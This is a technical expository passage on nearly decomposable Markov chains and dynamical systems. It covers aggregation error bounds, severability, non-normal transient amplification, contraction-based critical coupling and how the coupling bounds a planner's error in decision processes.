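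In *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, G. W. Stewart (1990; not William J. Stewart, Dayar's co-author) found that the long-run distribution of such chains is quite sensitive to changes in the transition probabilities, but that the resulting change is not arbitrary. For example, in the well-behaved chain with a switching probability of 0.3, doubling the exit probability from A changes the long-run distribution from one quarter for each state to (1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/3). The weight of block A falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but the split inside each block stays even.

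Barlow, in *Perturbation results for nearly uncoupled Markov chains with applications to iterative methods*, is more reassuring. Standard theory classes these chains as very sensitive, but Barlow shows that they usually lead to well-conditioned problems when their structure is taken into account. The two-state formula suggests how both can be right. If *a* grows by 10 per cent of its own size, the weight falls from 50 to 47.6 per cent, whether *a* and *b* started at 0.001 or at 0.3. A nearly decomposable chain is therefore no more sensitive than others to proportional errors in the crossing probabilities, but it is very sensitive to errors of a fixed absolute size, because those can be large compared with a tiny probability.

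This is more useful when the matrix is known than when its entries are estimated from observation. As a rule of thumb, estimating an exit probability to within 10 per cent requires about 100 observed exits, which takes around 100,000 steps inside the block if the probability is 0.001. Stewart notes that the probabilities in loosely coupled systems may be hard to determine accurately. Careless rounding can cause a similar error. Rounding a 0.9989 chance of staying to 0.999 reduces the exit probability from 0.0011 to 0.001, or by 9 per cent. Barlow reports that ordinary Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, gives poor results on such chains, while methods that alternate between blocks and totals can reach the better accuracy if stopped at the right point.

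### Bounds that one can calculate

Dayar and Stewart calculate a lower and an upper limit for each long-run weight instead of estimating it. In the eight-state chain, a process in the first block moves to the second with a probability between 0.0003 and 0.0009, depending on its exact state. The probability of moving from the second block to the first is between 0.0004 and 0.0009. The average over a block must lie within its range, so one can insert the extreme values and solve a small system with one equation per block. For the first block, this gives a long-run probability between 16 and 37 per cent, while the true value is 22.25 per cent.

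These limits are wide because they don't account for where the process spends its time within each block. Dayar and Stewart warn that the bounds will generally not be tight. But the method sometimes determines a block's weight exactly. Every state outside the third block enters it with probability 0.0001, and every state inside leaves with the same probability, so the block's long-run weight is one half whatever happens within the blocks.

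For forecasts a given number of steps ahead, Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, extended earlier work into a general formula. Let *P̂* be the small chain with one state per block, and let *V* be a matrix that spreads each block's total over its states according to a fixed internal pattern. There are two ways to get from today's totals to tomorrow's full distribution. One can move the totals forward with *P̂* and then spread them out, or spread them out first and move every state forward with the true matrix *P*. The difference between the results is the new error that a single step adds. A transition matrix never enlarges errors that already exist, so the contributions at most add up:

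$$\text{error after }k\text{ steps}\;\le\;\text{initial error}+\frac{k}{2}\,\lVert \hat P V-VP\rVert_\infty$$

The double bars stand for the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The factor of one half appears because error here means the largest difference between the true and approximate probabilities of any set of states. Michel and Siegle instead use the sum of absolute differences, which is twice as large. A finer version weights each block's contribution by the probability of being in that block. A continuous-time version limits the rate at which the error grows.

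Applied to the chain with slow blocks, with an even split as the pattern, the formula allows an extra error of 0.05 percentage points per step. It gives exactly the same figure if the switching probability is 0.3, because switching within a block cancels out of the calculation. The true errors are very different. For a process that starts in A1 or A2 with equal probability, they are as follows:

| After 1,000 steps | Switching probability 0.3 | Switching probability 0.0001 |
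|---|---|---|
| Bound on the error | 50% | 50% |
| True error | 0.08% | 29% |

From this start, the block totals happen to be exactly right in both chains, so all of the error is in the split within blocks. The bound is correct in both cases. In the fast chain, it guarantees 1 per cent accuracy for only 20 steps, although the true error stays below 0.1 per cent. The formula adds up the error from each step and ignores mixing, which removes most of that error.

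The initial error does not shrink in the formula either. In the earlier four-state chain, where crossing is equally likely from every state, a single step adds no error. But if the process starts in A1, the even split is initially wrong by 50 percentage points, and the bound stays at that level for ever. The true error falls to half a percentage point by step 5. Restarting the calculation at that point gives a bound of half a percentage point for all later times, but this requires first working out how far the block has mixed.

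Michel and Siegle show that such bounds are tight in general for forecasts over a given number of steps, so they can't be improved for every chain at once. The bounds are not tight for stationary distributions, where they limit only how much a proposed distribution changes in one step. In a nearly decomposable chain, that change can be small even when the distribution is far from stationary. In the symmetric four-state chain, for example, a distribution with all its probability spread evenly over block A changes by 0.1 percentage points per step but is 50 percentage points away from the stationary distribution.

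Dropping the requirement that aggregates be blocks of states allows smaller errors with the same number of variables. In *The Arnoldi Aggregation for Approximate Transient Distributions of Markov Chains*, Sonnentag, Michel and Siegle (2025) repeatedly multiply the initial distribution by *P*. They then construct the aggregates from the resulting distributions using the Arnoldi iteration, a standard algorithm for turning such a sequence into a set of perpendicular directions. An aggregate can then contain any portion of any state, even a negative portion, and the reduced system is no longer a Markov chain. With *j* variables it reproduces the first *j* − 1 steps exactly, and no smaller system can do so. Exact forecasts for ten steps from a known start therefore take at most eleven variables, however many states there are. This saves computation, but constructing the aggregates still requires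 the true matrix.

The error can grow after those first steps. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (Sonnentag, 2025) uses a nearly completely decomposable chain to show that the error of Arnoldi aggregation can equal the general bound, so weak links between blocks alone do not justify a better general bound for this method. Sonnentag and colleagues needed a rule for when to stop adding variables, and they decided against using the bound because it takes a lot of computation. Simpler signals failed on a network model with 842 states, showing nothing unusual near 234 variables, where the model has an exact reduction. The rule they adopted followed the true error well in all their tests, although nobody has proved that it must.

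*Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds* (Hu, Taylor and Zhang, 2026) gives the most recent bound, which concerns the probability of reaching a chosen goal within a given time. In its example, the process leaves the two states of a block at rates of 2 and 8 per unit of time, so the average waiting times are 1/2 and 1/8, with a mean of 5/16. The paper therefore gives the block a rate of 16/5, the harmonic mean of 2 and 8. The ordinary average, 5, would make the reduced chain run too fast.

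A process that starts in this block ends in one of two final states. If one of them is the goal, the reduced chain puts the probability of eventually reaching it at 83 per cent, while the true figure is 87.5 per cent from one starting state and 75 per cent from the other. To bound such errors, Hu and colleagues track two quantities for each block, one for the average error and one for the variation around it. They proved in the proof-checking language Lean that the bound holds for every time horizon. The bound is specific to the goal, so it can take into account that some differences between states hardly affect the outcome. But its coefficients still depend on the transition rates of every state in every block.

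### Testing a single block

One can calculate severability, the average of a block's retention and mixing, from the block's own part of the matrix. Let *Q* be the part of *P* that describes moves within a block of *k* states. The rows of *Qᵗ* contain the probabilities of being in each state of the block after *t* steps without having left it. Retention ρ is the average of the row sums. For mixing μ, one divides each row by its sum, which gives a distribution *q*ᵢ for every starting state *i*, and measures how far these lie from their average *q̄*:

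$$\rho(t)=\frac1k\,\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}Q^t\mathbf 1,\qquad \mu(t)=1-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}d(q_i,\bar q),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{\rho(t)+\mu(t)}2$$

Here *d* is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any set of states, and σ is the severability.

Yu and colleagues prove a bound on the error from replacing a block with a single state. If the block has severability σ at time *T*, and at most *K* flows into it at any step, the forecast of what flows out is never wrong by more than a constant times (1 − σ)*K*. The constant can depend on the number of states in the block but not on their transition probabilities. Ignoring the block's response up to *T* causes an error of the same order.

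The test correctly picks out the slow blocks. In the well-behaved four-state chain, severability peaks at 0.996. In the slow chain it starts at 0.75 and never rises above that, because probability leaks out faster than the states mix. A two-state block scores 0.75 at time zero, before any mixing, because retention is perfect and the formula for mixing gives 1/*k*, or one half, where *k* is the number of states. A block of 24 states starts at about 0.52, so scores are easiest to compare between blocks of similar size.

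In the power-grid experiment, the three natural parts scored between 0.75 and 0.81, while the two arbitrary pieces scored 0.61 and 0.65. When Yu and colleagues collapsed an arbitrary piece into a single variable, the voltage angles in the rest of the grid deviated widely from their true course.

The theorem bounds the error for this grid by an unknown constant times 0.25, which is one minus the severability of 0.75, so the theorem alone guarantees little. The evidence for the reduced model comes from the simulation, which was a fairly easy test because the starting angles matched within each part. A single variable could therefore describe the collapsed part accurately at the start, and its nodes did not first have to settle.

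A test for one block at a time is especially useful when blocks run at different speeds. Yu and colleagues vary their four-state chain so that each level of probability is much smaller than the one before. For example, suppose the states of block A switch with probability 0.1 and leak with probability 0.001, while those of B switch with probability 0.00001 and leak with probability 0.0000001. A single variable describes A well from about step 10 until about step 1,000, before much has leaked out. For B, that period runs from about step 100,000 to step 10 million. The two periods do not overlap, so the Simon–Ando theorem does not apply, but the local result still holds for each block.

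The same thing happened in a larger network, where Yu and colleagues attached five tightly knit groups of five nodes to a looser network of 50. After two steps, their search found the groups of five but not the network of 50. After 16 steps, it found the network of 50, but the five small groups had merged into one.

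## When can weak links have large effects?

A weak link can have a large effect even when the blocks on both sides of it settle fairly quickly. Some blocks amplify a small disturbance so much before it dies away that even the small fraction crossing the link is large. A nonlinear block may also respond disproportionately to a small input, as when a fire spreads through a small hole in a wall.

### Disturbances that grow before they fade

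Take a block with two variables, *x* and *y*, that change as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x(t+1)\\y(t+1)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&10\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x(t)\\y(t)\end{pmatrix}$$

Although both eigenvalues are 0.9, a disturbance to *y* can make *x* grow before it decays. A disturbance to *x* alone loses a tenth of its size at each step. But if *x* starts at 0 and *y* at 1, then *x* equals 10*t* · 0.9*ᵗ*⁻¹ after *t* steps. It is 10 after the first step, peaks at about 38.7 after nine or ten, and takes more than sixty steps to fall below 1.

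Suppose a link of 0.01 runs from *x* to a variable *z* in the next block. When *x* peaks, the link adds about 0.39 to *z* in a single step. If *z* keeps 90 per cent of its value from one step to the next, these additions accumulate and *z* reaches 2.85 after 19 steps, nearly three times the size of the original disturbance.

This is consistent with the Simon–Ando theorem, because how much coupling the theorem allows depends on the blocks. To keep the effect on *z* below 0.01, the link would have to be weaker than about 0.000035. A link of 0.0026 would be weak enough for a disturbance that starts in *x*, because that disturbance is never amplified.

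The eigenvalues don't reveal the growth because they describe how each pattern shrinks, not how the patterns combine. If the lower 0.9 is changed to 0.89, the block has two separate eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (1, −0.001), which point in almost the same direction. The disturbance (0, 1) is 1,000 times the first minus 1,000 times the second, so their contributions to *x* cancel at the start. But the first shrinks by 10 per cent a step and the second by 11 per cent, so the cancellation soon fails and *x* climbs to 37. If the eigenvectors were perpendicular, a small disturbance could not contain such large, cancelling contributions.

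Mathematicians call a matrix non-normal if it has no full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. In the original block, the two eigenvectors have merged into one. *Topological resilience in non-normal networked systems* (2017) gives the general pattern for continuous time as *tᵐ*⁻¹*e*^(*λt*), where λ is the repeated eigenvalue and *m* is greater than one. This expression grows at first because of the factor *tᵐ*⁻¹, then shrinks as the exponential decay takes over.

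*Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks* (2025) stresses that non-normality alone is not enough for growth. If the 10 in the block were replaced by any positive number below 0.19, the matrix would still be non-normal, but the combined size of *x* and *y* (the square root of *x*² + *y*²) would fall at every step.

Feedback makes the effect worse. Suppose a second link of 0.01 runs from *z* back to *y*. The largest eigenvalue of the three-variable system is then exactly 1, even though each block is stable by itself and no link between blocks exceeds 0.01. If the links were any stronger, the disturbance would grow forever. An analyst who knew only the eigenvalues of the blocks and the size of the links could not predict this.

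### Food webs and other networks

Ecologists call an ecosystem stable if it eventually returns to its earlier state after a disturbance, and reactive if some disturbances grow first. *Bounds on transient instability for complex ecosystems* (2015) points out that whether a disturbance grows depends on which species it hits. In continuous time, the fastest possible initial growth rate is the largest eigenvalue of (*M* + *M*ᵀ)/2, where *M* is the system's matrix and *M*ᵀ is its transpose. The eigenvalues of *M* itself determine the long-run rate.

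Asllani, Lambiotte and Carletti (2018), in *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks*, computed both rates for a large collection of real networks. For the dry-season food web of the cypress wetlands of South Florida, which has 128 nodes and 2,137 links, the initial rate is 217.6 and the long-run rate is 65.1. If each species also damped its own disturbances at a rate *s*, the ecosystem would be stable for any *s* above 65.1, but some disturbances would still grow at first unless *s* exceeded 217.6. The units are arbitrary, so the gap between the rates matters more than their values. The rates were calculated from a map of the links between species, and nobody observed a disturbed wetland to check whether the growth occurs.

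Strong non-normality is associated with hierarchy, in which links run mostly from lower-ranked nodes to higher-ranked ones. Asllani and colleagues ordered the nodes to put as much of the total link weight as possible on one side of the diagonal, then measured the imbalance between the two sides. It is 0.95 for the food web of Little Rock Lake in Wisconsin and 1.00 for the citations to a 1967 paper, but only 0.04 for Chicago's roads, most of which run both ways. The link of 10 in the small block above is an extreme case, since *y* drives *x* but *x* does not drive *y*.

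Asllani and colleagues also simulated amplification in a nonlinear system. Every node had two stable levels, zero and a positive one. They pushed the nodes slightly away from zero on a hierarchical network and on a symmetric version of it. In the linear approximation, both networks return to zero at the same long-run rate. In the full simulation, only the symmetric network returned to zero. On the hierarchical network, the disturbance grew enough to move the system to the other equilibrium, where it stayed. *Transient Instability and Patterns of Reactivity in Diffusive-Chemotaxis Soil Carbon Dynamics* (2025) describes the same mechanism in a model of soil carbon, in which an even distribution is stable against very small disturbances but transient growth can turn it into lasting patches.

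The initial growth rate of a disturbance does not determine how large its peak will be. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021) compares two systems that have the same initial growth rate, about 1.05, and return to equilibrium at the same long-run rate, but behave quite differently in between. A more useful measure is the amplification envelope, the largest size that a disturbance of size one can reach at each later time. Computing it requires the block's whole matrix.

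Asllani and colleagues also warn that the eigenvalues of a strongly non-normal matrix can change a lot when its entries change slightly, and that data on real networks often have missing links or incorrect weights. In the block above, replacing the zero with 0.001 raises the largest eigenvalue from 0.9 to 1.

### Why probabilities do not grow

None of this can happen to the probabilities in a Markov chain, because a transition matrix never enlarges the difference between two distributions. Suppose one forecast assigns the frog's east pad 5 percentage points more probability than another does. One step of the chain divides those 5 points among the possible next states. Some may be cancelled by points from pads where the first forecast was lower, but the 5 points cannot grow. No more than δ of a block's probability can leave at each step, however strong the links inside the block are.

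This protects the probabilities but not quantities that depend on them. A 0.1 per cent chance of entering a state with a loss of 10,000 still adds 10 to the expected loss.

The size of δ also depends on what counts as a state. One can describe the variables *x*, *y* and *z* as a Markov chain by treating every combination of their values as a separate state. A link of 0.01 then changes *z* slightly at every step, with certainty. This small physical influence greatly changes the transition probabilities, so the chain's δ is not small. The guarantee applies to a planner's domain only if a weak link means a small chance of crossing between domains, rather than a small change that always happens.

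### Blocks that forget where they started

For nonlinear systems, contraction theory takes over the role that eigenvalues play in linear ones. A system is contracting if any two copies of it, started in different states, approach each other exponentially. For some rate β above zero and some constant χ of at least 1, the distance between the copies obeys

$$\text{distance at time }t\;\le\;\chi\,e^{-\beta t}\times\text{initial distance}$$

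If a disturbance of size at most *D* keeps pushing one of the copies, the distance eventually stays below about χ*D*/β. The effect of a contracting block's starting state therefore dies out, and outside disturbances cause only a limited error, whether or not the block is linear. With a single variable, the condition is that a rise in the variable lowers its rate of change by at least β times as much. With several, one chooses units or a changing set of coordinates in which to measure distance, then checks a matrix of such slopes.

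The two-variable block does not contract in ordinary distance, because disturbances grow. If *y* is measured in units 53 times smaller, the link of 10 falls to about 0.189 and the distance shrinks at every step. But this choice of units makes the constant χ equal to 53, and χ multiplies every error bound.

### The building with a miswired air conditioner

Bousquet and Slotine (2015), in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*, used this theory to find out how weak the links must be in a nonlinear version of Simon's building. Theirs has two floors with two rooms each and loses no heat to the outside. Let *x*₁₂ be the temperature of the second room on the first floor, and so on. With a dot for the rate of change, the first floor follows

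$$\begin{aligned}\dot x_{11}&=f(x_{12}-x_{11})+\delta\,g_1(x_{21}-x_{11})\\ \dot x_{12}&=-f(x_{12}-x_{11})+\delta\,g_2(x_{22}-x_{12})\end{aligned}$$

The second floor gains whatever heat the first loses. The function *f* gives the flow between rooms on the same floor, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ give the flows between floors, which δ scales down.

If heat always flows from warm to cold, the building is stable however strong the links are. Bousquet and Slotine therefore added a fault. Someone installs a small air conditioner to bring the second room on each floor to the same temperature, but swaps the two thermostats, so the machine heats the warmer room and cools the colder one. In the simulation, *f* and *g*₁ both give a heat flow of *u* + ½ sin *u* for a temperature difference of *u*, while *g*₂ is half as strong and acts in the opposite direction.

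As long as the rooms on each floor stay close to one temperature, the fault is harmless. The working link between the floors carries twice as much heat from the warmer floor to the cooler one as the air conditioner carries the other way, so the floors still converge. With stronger links, the air conditioner widens the temperature difference between its two rooms faster than heat exchange with the neighbouring rooms can reduce it, and the growing difference makes the air conditioner move even more heat.

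Bousquet and Slotine's critical coupling marks how far one can safely go:

$$\delta_c=\frac{1}{\dfrac{\chi_f}{\beta_f}\left(a+\dfrac{\chi_s}{\beta_s}\,bc\right)}$$

Here β and χ describe the contraction of the fast variables (*f*, the differences between rooms on a floor) and the slow one (*s*, the difference between floors). Through the weak links, *a* limits how strongly the room differences act on themselves, *b* how strongly the floor difference acts on the room differences, and *c* how strongly the room differences act on the floor difference. Bousquet and Slotine use χ = 1 for both parts, β*f* = 1/2, β*s* = 1/4, *a* = √2/4, *b* = 3/4 and *c* = √2/2, which gives √2/7, or about 0.20. Their Remark 8 mistakenly prints the reciprocal of this formula, which would allow a coupling of 4.95.

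They started the building from random temperatures between −5 and 5 and ran it at three coupling strengths. Because *f* and *g*₁ are the same function, δ is also the strength of the healthy link between floors relative to the links within a floor.

| Coupling δ | Multiple of the critical value | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | Rooms on a floor evened out, then the floors converged |
| 0.51 | 2.5 | Several equilibria appeared, which the simplified model does not predict |
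| 1.01 | 5 | The building was often unstable |

A linear calculation from the equations agrees with the middle row. The state in which all four rooms have the same temperature becomes unstable at δ = 0.5, just below the coupling that Bousquet and Slotine chose.

The value √2/7 itself is less certain. The constant *c* looks about three times too small for these equations, while a missing factor of two makes the rooms on a floor appear to even out more slowly than they do. These errors partly offset each other and do not affect the simulations. The experiment is also a mild test of weak links, because the building departed from the expected behavior only when the links between floors were half as strong as those within floors, or equally strong, and few people would call such links weak.

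### What holds below the critical coupling

Below δ*c*, Bousquet and Slotine prove that the simplified model works without assuming that anything is linear or close to equilibrium. The fast variables stay within a calculable distance of their settled values:

$$\text{largest deviation}\;\le\;\frac{\chi_f\times\text{initial deviation}+\delta K}{1-\delta/\delta_c}$$

*K* is a constant that depends on the blocks and on how far apart they start. The denominator doubles the bound at half the critical coupling and multiplies it by ten at nine tenths. At the critical value the bound is infinite and guarantees nothing.

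Like the general bounds for Markov chains, this one can be loose. Suppose all the rooms on a floor start at the same temperature, the two floors start 10 degrees apart, and δ is half the critical value. With Bousquet and Slotine's constants, the bound allows a difference of about 9 degrees between two rooms on the same floor. A direct estimate from the equations gives about half a degree.

Their analysis slightly changes Simon's claim that only aggregates matter between blocks in the long run. In the nonlinear case, the settled value of every fast variable in a block may affect neighbouring blocks, not just the block's total or average. The slow variables still determine those settled values, so a small model is possible, but a plain average may be the wrong summary.

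Many systems have more than two levels, such as cubicles within rooms within a building. Bousquet and Slotine expect each level to need its own separation in speed from the next, and the critical couplings to multiply as a result. If the critical coupling were 0.2 at both steps, the cubicles would have to settle about 25 times faster than the whole building. A large gap between the fastest and slowest levels is therefore not enough if two neighbouring levels run at almost the same speed.

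Later work has made such conditions easier to check. Standard proofs for nonlinear systems with fast and slow parts often show only that some sufficiently small coupling exists, much as Simon and Ando did. Cothren, Bullo and Dall'Anese (2023), in *Online Feedback Optimization and Singular Perturbation via Contraction Theory*, give explicit limits based on contraction rates and on how steeply each part responds to the other. They also allow for outside disturbances that change over time, with an error bound that grows with the speed of change. Their intended application is controllers that adjust a power grid or similar plant while it is still responding to the previous adjustment.

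Carnevale, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory*, prove a similar result for systems that move in steps. The slow part changes by δ times some function of both parts, and the whole system converges if

$$\delta<\frac{c_S\,(1-c_F)}{L_{\text{fix}}\,L_S\,(c_S+L_R)}$$

as long as δ is also below 1. At each step, the fast part's distance from its settled value shrinks to at most *c_F* times what it was. The slow part would shrink by at least a fraction *c_S* per step if δ were 1 and the fast part always settled instantly. The three *L*s limit how far the fast part's settled value moves with the slow part, how strongly the slow part responds when the fast part is off that value, and how steeply the slow part's own movement varies.

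For example, let *s* be slow and *z* fast, with

$$s(t+1)=s(t)+\delta\,[\,0.5\,s(t)-z(t)\,],\qquad z(t+1)=0.9\,z(t)+0.1\,s(t)$$

Once *z* has settled, it equals *s*, and *s* then shrinks towards zero. But while *z* lags behind, *s* feeds its own growth. The formula guarantees convergence for δ below 0.05, but the system remains stable up to about 0.18, after which the lag produces ever larger swings. The guaranteed limit is between three and four times lower than the actual one here, but calculating it takes only five numbers about the two parts. Like all the results in this section, the guarantee assumes that the links are fixed, but an agent's choices may change them.

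### Chaos, and Simon's later view

Some systems amplify small disturbances. A simple chaotic system doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and keeps only the fractional part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. A disturbance of 0.001 also doubles at each step, and after nine steps it is about a half, which makes the forecast useless. A disturbance of one in a million takes 19 steps to grow that large. Making the link a thousand times weaker therefore adds only ten steps of accurate forecasting, whereas in a Markov chain it would make a forecast that ignores the link last about a thousand times longer.

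Chaos inside a block need not disrupt its neighbours, though. From almost any starting point, the doubled number spends half its time below 0.5, and a slow neighbour may respond only to that average. Bousquet and Slotine say their approach extends to fast variables that keep fluctuating, if the fluctuations average out over a short time. The block's long-run influence on others may then still be simple, even though nobody can predict its detailed behaviour far ahead.

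*Simon on complexity*, a commentary on the 1996 edition of Simon's book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, says that he added a chapter discussing chaos theory favourably, alongside evolutionary simulations and cellular automata (grids of cells that follow simple local rules). But most of the material on near-decomposability came from his 1962 article, and he did not change his position on it. He still thought that one could build a nearly independent theory for each level of a system and then connect the levels.

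The commentary calls this incomplete, because nonlinearity makes it hard to separate the influences of connected subsystems. It gives the 2011 uprisings in Arab cities as a possible case, where a broken phone chain or one leader's defection might have decided whether a protest grew. It presents this as plausible speculation, without data on how the protests responded to small events. An introduction to a reprint of *The Architecture of Complexity* is more sympathetic to Simon. It argues that complexity needs structure, which chaos alone does not provide, and that later researchers could have saved themselves trouble by taking him seriously. But it also says he was too optimistic about the links that cut across a hierarchy, because those links are nonlinear.

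## What becomes of the theorem when an agent chooses the actions?

Simon and Ando's theorem assumes one fixed transition matrix, but an agent that chooses its policy also chooses the matrix. For a planner, the coupling δ therefore has to be the largest probability of leaving the block in one step under any available policy, not just under the agent's usual behaviour.

Suppose the wind carries the frog out of the north pond with probability 0.001 a day. A reed grows beside the west pad, and if the frog climbs it, the probability rises to 0.2. The frog climbs it on only one in a thousand of its days on the west pad, so an observer who counts departures from there finds a rate of about 0.0012 and concludes that the ponds are nearly separate. Now suppose that the reed has slightly more flies than the pads. A planner that models only the north pond will send the frog up the reed whenever it can,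 an action the observer's records hardly cover, and the rate will rise to 0.2.

δ can be found by checking each action in each state, without going through every policy. A policy's probability of leaving the block from a given state is an average over the actions it may take there, so it can't exceed the probability for the action most likely to leave. A block with ten states and three actions in each has 59,049 deterministic policies but only 30 state-action pairs to check. If the designer can remove the reed from the list of actions, δ returns to 0.001 for every remaining policy.

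Mixing is harder to check. Abbad and El bahja assume that, once the weak links are removed, no action leads out of a block and every policy can take the process from any state in a block to any other state in that block. The second assumption fails if the frog may refuse to jump. If it stays on both pads, each pad becomes its own block, and the pond no longer has a single internal pattern. If it stays on one pad but jumps from the other, it still settles into a single pattern, so checking the action on one pad at a time would miss the problem.

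### A bound for one plan

The short-run half of the theorem survives the change best. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let the planner's model match the real block exactly, except that it replaces each exit with some move inside the block. Now run the same plan of *H* steps in the model and in reality, from the same starting state. The two behave alike until the first real exit. The probability that an exit has occurred within *t* steps is at most 1 − (1 − δ)*ᵗ*, and after an exit the model can be wrong by at most 1 per step. The first reward comes before any move, so the model gets it right. Adding up the rest gives

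$$\text{error}\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left[1-(1-\delta)^t\right]\;=\;H-\frac{1-(1-\delta)^H}{\delta}\;\le\;\frac{\delta H(H-1)}{2}$$

With δ = 0.005 and *H* = 10, the last expression is 0.225, compared with a maximum possible reward of 10.

The planner then picks the plan that looks best in its model. The model may undervalue the truly best plan by as much as 0.225 and overvalue the chosen one by the same amount, so the planner loses at most twice the error, or 0.45.

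This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning about planning with an inaccurate model. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) showed that the middle expression in the formula is the exact worst case. Older proofs add a new error of δ at every step, even after the model has misplaced all of the probability. In the worst case, the block has one state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and the exit leads to a state that gives no reward and has no way back.

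For δ = 0.005, the two versions compare as follows:

| Steps in the plan | Simple bound | Exact worst case | Worst case as a share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.225 | 0.222 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 24.75 | 21.2 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 2,497.5 | 801 | 80% |

The simple bound grows roughly with the square of the horizon, and at 1,000 steps it exceeds the maximum reward. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1 per cent of the maximum reward, a planner can look only three steps ahead if δ = 0.005, or eleven if δ = 0.001.

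Large losses can occur at long horizons. Suppose a block has one state and two actions, each with an exit probability of 0.005. The first action gives no reward, and its exit leads to a place that gives 1 per step forever. The second gives 0.01, and its exit leads to a place that gives nothing. A planner that models only the block always chooses the second action. Over ten steps, it gets on average 0.12 less reward than if it had always chosen the first, well within the guarantee of 0.45. Over 1,000 steps, it gets about 2 on average instead of 801.

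*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats the tightness of such bounds as a sign that progress has to come from training models differently, not from a cleverer analysis of the same gap. The guarantee for a planner confined to one block can then be improved only by reducing δ or *H*, or by giving the planner some information about what lies beyond the exits.

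The argument doesn't require mixing. The bound holds even if a block's state always depends on where it started, because the planner's model tracks individual states instead of aggregates. But the argument does require the correct δ. In the pond with the reed, where each day's reward is at most 1, an analyst who took δ to be 0.0012 from the records would calculate an error of at most 0.054 over ten days. The true coupling is 0.2, which gives a bound of 9 out of a maximum total reward of 10.

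It also needs a limit on what the planner can gain or lose outside. If rewards outside the block can be as large as *B*, with *B* above 1, each step after an exit can add an error of *B* instead of 1:

$$\text{error}\;\le\;B\,\frac{\delta H(H-1)}{2}$$

For *B* = 100 and the ten-step plan, this is 22.5, more than twice what the planner could earn by staying inside. The chosen plan may then fall short of the best one by up to 22.7, because the model's estimate can be 22.5 too low for a plan that leads to the larger rewards outside and 0.225 too high for one that stays inside. Bringing the error back down to 0.225 would take a coupling of 0.00005. So even this simplest guarantee requires knowing that nothing outside matters far more to the planner than what it finds in its own block.

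The bound applies to a single plan of *H* steps, not to years of replanning, and it includes only the planner's own rewards, not harm to others.

### The interest rate and the coupling

For a planner that discounts smoothly, the comparison that matters is between its interest rate ρ and the coupling δ. As Lobel and Parr note, one can read a discount as a fixed chance at each step that the process stops. With an interest rate of ρ, that chance is ρ/(1 + ρ). If the process leaves the block with probability δ at each step it continues, then the probability *p* that it leaves before it stops satisfies

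$$p=\frac{1}{1+\rho}\left[\delta+(1-\delta)p\right],\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{\delta}{\delta+\rho}$$

With δ = 0.001, a planner with a horizon (1/ρ) of 10 steps has about a 1 per cent chance of an exit within its horizon. At 1,000 steps the chance is 50 per cent, and at 100,000 steps it is 99 per cent.

The same fraction is the largest possible error in a block-only model's estimate of discounted reward, as a share of the maximum. This follows from Lobel and Parr's bound for discounted rewards, with their discount factor written as 1/(1 + ρ). The original simulation lemma gives δ/ρ instead, which reaches 100 per cent when the horizon is 1,000 steps. The improvement is less useful for choosing plans, because the loss can be twice the error. Once ρ is as small as δ, the guarantee no longer rules out losing the entire reward.

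So there are three regimes. If ρ is much larger than δ, exits are rare within the horizon and the planner can treat its block as isolated. This holds for any fixed interest rate if the links are weak enough. If ρ is much smaller than δ, the process changes blocks many times within the horizon, so the planner cares about the long-run average reward, which depends little on the starting block. If the two are of similar size, the planner cares about both its current block and where it may go next.

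*Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues, 2016) relates discounted rewards to average rewards. When the interest rate ρ is low, the discounted reward per step is the long-run average plus roughly ρ times the bias, which measures the advantage of starting in one state rather than another. In a nearly decomposable chain, a good starting block remains an advantage for about 1/δ steps, so the bias is of the order of 1/δ. A planner is therefore indifferent to where it starts only if the interest rate is small compared with the probability of leaving the block, and even a rate of one in a million may not be small enough.

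Two states are enough to show how the regimes meet. A process switches between them with probability δ in either direction, and earns 1 per step in state one and nothing in state two. If it starts in state one, its discounted average reward per step is

$$\frac{\rho+\delta}{\rho+2\delta}$$

If δ shrinks to zero while ρ stays fixed, this approaches 1, the value of never leaving. If ρ shrinks to zero while δ stays fixed, it approaches 1/2. If δ and ρ are equal, it is 2/3, however small they are.

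In *Singular Perturbations of Markov Chains and Decision Processes*, Avrachenkov, Filar and Haviv call a perturbation singular if it can have a large effect no matter how small it is, as these weak links can in the long run.

### The limit control problem

Studying the middle regime means letting the links weaken and the horizon lengthen together. Quadrat and Delebecque (1981), in *Optimal control of Markov chains admitting strong and weak interactions*, set the interest rate proportional to the coupling, ρ = κδ, where κ is a fixed number. In the same year Phillips and Kokotovic, in *A singular perturbation approach to modeling and control of Markov chains*, worked in continuous time and rescaled it so that one new unit lasts 1/δ old units. On this slower time scale, the links between blocks have ordinary strength, while mixing inside the blocks becomes ever faster as δ goes to zero. The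 decision problem in the limit is called the limit control problem.

In Abbad and El bahja's version it has one state per block. To act in block *I* means to choose a whole local policy *a*, with an action *aᵢ* for every state *i* of the block. If the block had no exits, it would settle under this policy into an internal pattern *v*(*a*). Write δ*d*(*j* | *i*, *aᵢ*) for the probability of crossing from state *i* to a state *j* in another block. The block's reward and its links are then averages over the pattern:

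$$\bar r_I(a)=\sum_{i\in I}v_i(a)\,r(i,a_i),\qquad q_{IJ}(a)=\sum_{i\in I}v_i(a)\sum_{j\in J}d(j\mid i,a_i)$$

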